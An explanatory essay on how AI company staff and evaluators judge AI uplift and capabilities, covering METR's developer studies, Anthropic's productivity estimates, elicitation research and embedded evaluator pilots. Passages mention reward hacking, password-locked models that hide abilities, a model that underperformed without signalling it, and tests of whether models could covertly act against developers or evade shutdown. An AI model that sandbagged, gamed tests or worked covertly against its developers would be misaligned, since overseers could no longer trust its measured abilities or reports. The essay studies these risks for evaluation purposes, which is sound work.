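It is hard for staff at AI companies to judge how much their own models help them, because they never see how the same work would have gone without AI. A programmer who finishes a task in an hour with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken otherwise. Judging this should still be easier than forecasting what next year's models will do, because she uses this year's models every day. But daily use gives her plenty of practice without much of the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expert intuition needs.

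Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people get done, or how much faster, with an AI tool than without it. They have studied it most closely in programming, which is a large part of building AI.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The best-known experiment is METR's, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

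The programmers had to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. This avoided a problem with some earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise both counts without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

The programmers took 19 percent longer to do the tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

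The programmers were reasonably good at judging their work in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This looks like another case of fractionated expertise.

Becker and colleagues also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they wrongly thought it was faster.

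These programmers were insiders to their own projects but not to AI. Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, and paid them more the closer their forecasts were to the result. These experts expected AI to cut the time by 38 percent, and 34 economists expected 39 percent. Both groups' forecasts were further from the result than the programmers' were.

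The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. The projects were large and old, with strict standards, and the programmers knew them very well, which left AI little room to help. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The models are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence of what AI does for programmers today. The finding that the programmers misjudged AI's effect may stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people's ability to notice the effect of a tool.

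### Programmers who would not work without AI

In February 2026 METR (2026) published early results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results with the earlier beliefs and forecasts. A negative number means the work took less time with AI. The last column converts each change into a speed, where 1 means no effect.

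| | Change in time with AI | 95 percent interval | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, 2025 | −24% | | 1.32 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | | 1.25 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | | 1.61 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Measured again, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Measured again, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

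METR called the result for the returning programmers "a speedup of -18%", meaning that they took 18 percent less time with AI. The phrase is easy to misread, since a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes their estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the first experiment, although that experiment had found that programmers took 19 percent more time with AI.

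Both new intervals include zero, so chance could explain the apparent gains. METR was more worried about the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

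For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it cuts her total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 percent. If she keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the experimenters see only six tasks, on which AI saves one hour out of twelve. They would report a saving of 8 percent, even if they made no other mistake.

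METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do slow work by hand. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and only very weak evidence of how much AI now helped.

The programmers who refused to take part were probably right that AI helped them, given how much the tools had improved. But their refusal is evidence only that they believed this, and the first experiment had shown that such beliefs can be wrong. As programmers rely more on AI, it becomes harder to recruit them for experiments that test whether it helps.

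### Speed and value

METR also ran a survey, which is cheaper than an experiment and does not require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

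Speed here means how much longer the same work would have taken without AI. Value means what the work is worth to the person, their team or their managers. The two differ because people choose different work once AI makes some of it quick. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week building a website with AI. Without AI, it would have taken her 30 times as long, or 120 hours. If the other 36 hours of her week are unchanged, she has done 156 hours' worth of work in 40, which makes her 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to her research, she has produced little more of value than before.

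In a note on the same problem, METR (2026) gives a more ordinary example. A software engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making changes to code, which take five hours each. She therefore finishes four documents and four-fifths of a change. AI then cuts the time for a change to one hour, so she finishes four documents and four changes a day. The gain depends on how METR calculates it:

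| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on her old work | It took 8 hours and would now take 4.8 | 67% |
| Speed on her new work | It takes 8 hours and would once have taken 24 | 200% |
| Value | The square root of documents times changes rises from 1.79 to 4 | 124% |

The square root is only a simple way to represent an engineer who needs both kinds of work, but some gap between the measures will appear whenever people switch to tasks that AI does well. As long as they choose their tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two gains in speed. But people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, so if they misjudge that, the gain in value can fall outside this range.

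METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives examples from METR's offices, such as redoing all the statistics for a project to make a single check.

METR did not fully trust the answers about value either. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Seven respondents gave estimates of ten times or more on at least two value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

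The respondents also recalled that in March 2025 AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3. METR's first experiment, which was running then, found a slowdown. The people and tasks differed, so the two results do not contradict each other. But 1.3 is close to the speedup that the programmers in the experiment wrongly believed they had gained, so another year of experience does not seem to have lowered people's estimates of how much the earlier tools helped.

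METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR offers four explanations. Its staff knew about the experiment, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or corrected them too far. They may do work that AI helps with less, or be less able to switch to work that AI helps with more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is the most flattering to METR.

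The survey cannot show which explanation is right. If it is one of the first two, other people's estimates would also fall if they knew about the experiment, though it would be unclear whether they should fall that far. If it is one of the last two, METR's staff may have judged their own gains correctly, but their answers give no reason to doubt anyone else's. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to measure how much AI helps METR's staff, and METR has found it very hard to measure this for programmers.

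### Anthropic's estimates of its own uplift

Anthropic has published more figures of this kind than its rivals have, or at least better-known ones. They come from its staff survey (Anthropic, 2025), its essay warning about AI that builds its successors, and its reports on its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the August 2026 risk report. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) covers the newest figure, which Anthropic published in September.

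| Period | Figure | What Anthropic was estimating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.5 times | Each person's productivity | Survey of 132 staff |
| March 2026 | About 4 times | Each person's output on projects they would have done anyway | Poll of 130 staff |
| April 2026 | "Well short of" 2 times | Overall pace of the company's AI progress | Company's judgement |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code added per engineer per day | Count of lines |
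| August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Speed of AI research | Company's judgement |
| August 2026 | 26 percent | Share of research and development that Claude "leads" | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

In the survey of August 2025, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their everyday work and were 50 percent more productive as a result. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20 percent. They also thought that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This extra work, about a sixth of their total, is the kind that raises speed more than value.

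Anthropic acknowledged METR's first experiment but thought its own staff might have avoided the same mistake. AI had slowed METR's programmers down in conditions such as large projects they knew well, and Anthropic's staff said they did not hand work to Claude in those conditions. This is a reasonable argument, but when the rules allowed METR's programmers to use AI, they were also free to work without it, and they still lost time. To avoid the mistake, Anthropic's staff would have had to be better at telling when AI helped. They may have been, since they had more practice with the tools, but we cannot find that out by asking them.

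Anthropic also reported that its engineers completed 67 percent more code changes per day after they adopted Claude Code, its programming tool. This count does not depend on anyone's impression, but Becker and colleagues had avoided using it as a measure because people who use AI may divide the same work into more pieces.

Anthropic has also used staff surveys as evidence about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the staff survey behind it gave little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence showed that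 the model could not do such research by itself.

### The fourfold gain

In the March 2026 poll, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic published the result but thought the true figure was "somewhat lower", because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question. It also cited METR's finding that programmers can overestimate the help they get. It still considered it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

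The wording of the poll should have ruled out the website problem, because Anthropic wanted to know about projects that people would have worked on regardless. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys often think instead about how long their present work would have taken by hand. The engineer in METR's example would then answer 200 percent when the right answer was 67 percent.

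Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was more sceptical. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it conducted the poll. The answer could also have meant several things. AI might help a company as much as having its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Or it might help as much as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because people get in each other's way and some work cannot be divided. Or staff might need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, even if they would never have chosen to do that work by hand.

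Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the first of these was about 1.55 times. It also thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, the most informed insiders disagreed with the median insider, and a poll that counted everyone equally would not have shown this.

Kwa tried to avoid relying on opinion by starting from the amount of code written. An eightfold increase in code does not make a researcher eight times as productive, because code is only part of the job. If researchers used to spend half their time on it, a standard economic model puts the productivity gain at the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Kwa then allowed for AI writing longer code than people do and speeding up unimportant code the most. A large correction for both brought the figure down to about 2, and Kwa settled on roughly 2.5.

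Unlike the staff's answers, this estimate is worked out in steps that others can dispute. One weak step is the assumption that researchers spend their time where it does the most good. If they write a lot of code because it has become easy and enjoyable, 2.5 is too high. But Kwa also left out any help that AI gives with work other than coding, which would make 2.5 too low.

Redwood's 1.55, Kwa's 2.5 and the poll's 4 are estimates of almost the same quantity over a span of about four months. Models improved quickly in that time, but most of the disagreement probably comes from how each figure was reached.

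### From one researcher to the whole company

Anthropic reported the fourfold gain but also said that AI had not come close to doubling the overall pace of progress. Both can be true, because a large gain on one kind of work produces a smaller gain in the process as a whole.

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes her five times as fast at it. The coding now takes two hours, so she finishes the week's work in 32 hours, which makes her 1.25 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the rest of her work would still take 30 hours, so she could be at most 1.33 times as fast.

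Her experiments also need computers, and AI does not give her more of them. Redwood estimates that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. With the same computers, a researcher who is 1.25 times as fast makes progress about 1.13 times as fast (1.25^0.55). Redwood also estimates that only two-thirds of AI progress comes from research, and the rest from using more computing power to train models. The overall gain is then two-thirds of 1.13 plus one-third, or 1.09, so by these estimates a fivefold gain in coding has made AI progress 9 percent faster.

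The table repeats the calculation for a researcher who spends half the week coding and for one who really is four times as fast at everything.

| | A quarter of the week on code | Half the week on code | Four times as fast at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at coding | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Researcher's overall speed | 1.25 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Progress in research | 1.13 | 1.32 | 2.15 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.75 |

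The last column is Redwood's own calculation. Its result depends heavily on the powers in the formula, which are guesses. Redwood considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for the researchers' share somewhat plausible, and these would change the 1.75 to about 1.3 or 2.1. The calculation also assumes that people do the same work as before, but those who use the time they save to do more of what AI is good at will gain somewhat more.

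Faster coding can also create delays elsewhere. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it. *Vibe Coding* describes a similar problem outside the AI companies, in records that the software firm Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. The gains for individual developers had lasted until May 2026, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than the gains.

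### The threshold of two

According to Redwood, Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in its assessment of the risks from automated research. In April Anthropic estimated that the gain to its staff would have to be about ten times larger before AI doubled the pace. Redwood thought a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. Kwa put it at about 3.5, partly because Kwa counted only research and left out the contribution of larger training runs. If either of them is right, Anthropic was much closer to its threshold than it believed.

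By August the company was less relaxed, and its risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. Anthropic has an interest in staying below a threshold it set for itself, and also in telling customers that its staff are four times as productive. It has not published how it estimates the overall pace, so outsiders cannot tell whether either interest affected the estimates.

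Even a correct figure below two can be falsely reassuring, because it measures only the acceleration that AI causes. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI's contribution just reached a doubling, barely meeting Anthropic's threshold, research would progress about five times as fast as before.

The newest figure, the 26 percent of research and development that Claude led, describes who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. The same is true of the share of code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this kind of measurement as one of three that AI companies should publish. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power.

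If Claude's 26 percent took none of people's time and was as valuable as the rest, the company would get 1.35 times as much done as its people could do without it (1 divided by 0.74). If the 26 percent consisted of Cadillac tasks, the gain would be close to nothing. If Claude also sped up the other 74 percent, the gain could be much larger. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's own models rated who had led the work. Applying the same method every month might still reveal a trend, and the share had been below 1 percent in February.

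The AI Futures Project derived a speed-up factor of about 1.7 from METR's November assessment. This outside estimate fits Anthropic's August statement that the speed-up was significant but below two, and it is far below the factor of 4 that the median employee had reported for individual output. The agreement with Anthropic's statement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the range around METR's figures is wide.

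## Claims that an AI system cannot do something

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which was a claim about what its models could not do. Companies and governments use such claims to decide which precautions they can go without, so a wrong one can lead them to skip a precaution they need. These claims are also the closest AI parallel to Heisenberg's "No" of 1944. "The model can't do it" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

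| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It failed when somebody tested it | Repeated attempts at the task itself, and a check that the test worked | Too few attempts, or a faulty test |
| Nobody has tested it | A list of what testers did and did not try | People take the lack of a result for a failure |
| It fails with this much effort | Results at several levels of effort, with the gains levelling off | Somebody tries harder, or tries something else |
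| No system of this kind could do it | An argument that holds for every such system | A single success refutes it |

One failed attempt is weak evidence even about the model that failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore runs each task six times. Six runs can still miss an ability, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts will fail all six more than half the time (0.9⁶ is 0.53). Some failures are also caused by problems with the test. METR often has to restart runs because its equipment or the task has broken, and it checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish.

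Gaps in testing are easy to overlook. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it does not measure every model. When it added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it had no published result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### What more effort can get out of the same model

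Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails under some conditions might succeed under better ones. A measured score is therefore a lower limit on ability, and researchers have often raised scores without building a new model.

The easiest method is to word the request differently. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by adding a short instruction to reason step by step. Anyone who had tested the model without that instruction would have reported in good faith that it was bad at arithmetic. Current models reason at length without being told to, so the instruction now adds little.

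Extra computation can also improve a model's results. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested a Google model on school mathematics problems. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised its score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave a model 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of software faults. At least one attempt worked for 56 percent of the faults, compared with 15.9 percent when the model had a single attempt. The 56 percent rate is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, which is easier in software than in most other fields.

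Tools made an even larger difference in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3 percent of a set of real software faults when it received some relevant files and had to propose a change, and 12.5 percent when it could search the project, edit files and run the code.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such gains by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. For most of the methods they reviewed, it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. Methods that involved further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A company that judges a model on the day of its release is therefore also guessing what other people will learn to do with it.

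A score is a lower limit on a model's ability, with two exceptions. First, a model can sometimes score points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, so METR has people review suspicious runs. Second, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most office work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

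An upper limit is much harder to establish, but testers can gather evidence for one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. If a model still fails after such training, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But testers need good examples to train on, and there may be none for a task that few humans can do.

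### Builders who said that AI could not

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine could not learn how the physical world works from text alone. His example was that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. Everyone knows this, he said, but "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He said that even a future "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year after the interview.

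LeCun claimed that no system of a certain kind could ever do something, so a single success was enough to refute him. His mistake was probably in the premise. Perhaps no book explains what happens to a cup when somebody pushes the table, but many describe spilled drinks and moved furniture, and a model can combine those descriptions. His defenders can say that a correct answer does not prove understanding, which may be true, but that is a different claim and much harder to test.

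LeCun made a more ambitious argument in a talk in March 2023. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens. He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000. He concluded in his slides that models of this kind were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

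The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Models now routinely run their own code and fix it when it fails, and they complete software tasks that take people more than a day. LeCun could reply that training models to check their work amounts to the redesign he had in mind, but they still write one token after another. He has a better case for his claim that such models could not be made factual, since they still state falsehoods with confidence.

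In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that existing AI agents could not use a computer properly, among other problems. "They're cognitively lacking and it's just not working," he said, and he thought it would take about a decade to fix the problems. The best score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, almost tripled during 2025. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code largely by hand in November to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December. Some of the problems he listed may well take a decade to fix, but his impression of what agents could do for a programmer was out of date within about two months.

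Other claims of this sort have held up. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported in the system card, a document describing how a company tested a model, that an early version was "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down". OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers had not been able to train the model further for these tasks. Nobody has since shown that GPT-4 could do them. The claim was limited to one model and a stated amount of effort, and it attracted little attention afterwards. Sweeping claims that fail get quoted for years, so the two by LeCun do not show how often builders are wrong when they say that AI cannot do something.

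### How companies word their verdicts

The largest AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability. Before a release, a company has to decide whether the model has crossed it, and usually has to argue that the model has not. When models were weak, a company could support that claim with tests the models had plainly failed.

Ruling out dangerous capabilities became harder in 2025. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that its earlier models could give serious help to someone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction, but it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, released in May. It had not established that the model could give such help, but applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI also took precautions with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause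 severe biological harm.

A company that says "We cannot rule it out" is describing the state of the evidence, and is being more candid than one that simply says no. But the phrase can mean anything from a remote chance to a likely one, so readers still have to ask for a number, as Rabi did when Fermi spoke of a "remote possibility."

Anthropic came to rely on its own staff to judge whether its models could automate research. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. The company's conclusion that the model could not do so rested mainly on a poll of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

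Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random, the sample is so small that the result would be compatible with as many as 17 percent of all staff believing the opposite (0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05). A larger poll would reduce that uncertainty but would still collect opinions. To find out whether a model can replace a junior researcher, a company would have to give it a junior researcher's work for a few months and compare the results.

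By April, when the company assessed Mythos Preview, the answers were no longer unanimous. One of 18 employees thought the company already had such a replacement, and four gave the model an even chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It may be right, since people can misread a question, but if a company goes back only to those who gave the surprising answer, its corrections can only make that answer less common. Physicists introduced a similar bias when they looked for mistakes only if their figure for the electron's charge was too far from Millikan's.

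METR would probably have rejected the low-risk conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report based on the report alone. It criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own testing and partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for about three months without any report of it automating an important field. Such a record of public use is good evidence, but it is available only after a company has released the model.

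A public verdict can also omit the qualifications made in private. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, put the speed-up of the company's research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate as a best estimate, but did not show how close the estimate was to the threshold.

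### Fast progress that is hard to measure

METR's report of 20 November 2026 contains the most recent public measurements of abilities relevant to AI research. Besides the doubling time of 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

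Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its staff then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

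The claim that AI cannot yet design a good evaluation is well supported as a description of how models performed in a test. It is a weak forecast, because models went from clearly failing to borderline in about a year.

The first of several reasons measurement has become harder is that the tests have too few tasks long enough for current models. METR's older set has few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had to estimate how long a person would take. Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, describes the effect on the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of progress, models would take about 13 months to get from the lower end of that interval to the upper. By May METR was warning that the old tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours,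 and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had already suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

When so few tasks separate the best models, choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older ones less. METR also averages only the successful human attempts at a task, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires do not know the project as well as someone who works on it every day.

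When a task has no checkable answer, somebody has to read and grade each result, so there are fewer results, and graders can disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Yet these tasks may matter most for whether AI can do research by itself.

People also disagree about how far test results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal time horizons from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, all at a success rate of 80 percent. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index of model scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But a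 gap that large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, and it gives reason to doubt that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can take over three days of an employee's work.

Testers have usually been able to assume that a model was attempting the task, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some work without indicating this in its output.

### Evaluators inside the companies

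AI companies have their newest models for some time before anyone else can use them, and outsiders cannot test those models without internal access. In late 2026 two companies began to give evaluators such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have "employee-like" access. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

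A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their pilots mostly examine how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour, rather than what the models can do. But behaviour also affects tests of ability, which are less reliable if a model may be holding back.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Limits on what it may publish |
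|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with broad access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions; remarks by employees need its formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
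| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays; the findings are mainly for its own researchers |

Both companies let evaluators disclose that restrictions affected their conclusions. METR exercised this right in its November assessment of Anthropic. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent other AI developers from getting useful information.

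The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious for anyone who wants to know what AI cannot do. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will work with at least one internal model for six weeks from early December, but their public report will cover only released models. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the public report finds that released models cannot do something, it won't tell readers whether OpenAI's newest internal model can, though the evaluators may also have tested that model. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

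OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but he praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily run a pilot at all.

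Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months examining training, testing and the use of models inside OpenAI. Within three weeks, the pilot's scope was in dispute. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes a complaint in early December by Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If Meinke's description is right and Apollo finds nothing wrong, its result will apply only to that part of the training.

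## The argument from Farm Hall to AI companies, premise by premise

Outside evaluators would matter less if the staff of AI companies could judge their own systems reliably. Someone who doubts that they can might argue from Farm Hall like this:

1. The physicists at Farm Hall were leading insiders, and they badly misjudged what was feasible.
2. Their situation caused the error. They had never worked out the critical mass, they had no contact with colleagues in enemy countries, they deferred to one authority, and they took their own means as the measure of what anyone could do.
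3. The people who build AI are in a similar situation.
4. Similar situations produce errors in the same direction.

If all four premises are true, AI builders underestimate what their own or their rivals' systems can do. The argument needs every premise, so someone who gives each a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all four only about a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, but then Farm Hall would not be the evidence for it.

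### Whether the physicists misjudged what was feasible

A defender of the physicists can say they were right about their own work. They knew a bomb was possible in principle, and their advice that Germany could not build one during the war was probably sound. They were wrong about the American project, where they were outsiders. On this reading, Farm Hall is a reason to trust what insiders say about their own laboratories and ignore what they say about others.

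The critical mass does not fit that reading, because it was a question in the physicists' own subject and required no foreign secrets. Yet Heisenberg's estimate on the night of 6 August was at least 20 times too high. The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Insiders can be badly wrong about how far a rival has got, and about a quantity in their own field if none of them has worked it out. That is still enough to worry anyone who relies on AI companies, but it is no reason to doubt what their staff have measured.

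### What caused the error

All four supposed causes were present at Farm Hall, so the episode alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered. Frisch and Peierls, in Birmingham, also had no official mandate, but they did the calculation. This suggests that the Germans got the critical mass wrong mainly because they had not done it.

Isolation explains that error poorly, because Heisenberg corrected it within eight days while still locked up in the same house. Isolation and the group's habit of reasoning from their own small budgets do help explain why they misjudged the Americans.

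There is less evidence that the physicists deferred to Heisenberg. Paul Lawrence Rose argued that they had accepted an early mistake because Heisenberg had made it. But that evening at Farm Hall, Hahn reminded Heisenberg of his earlier figure, and Wirtz corrected him about methods of separation. Nobody else offered a figure, perhaps out of deference or perhaps because none of them had one.

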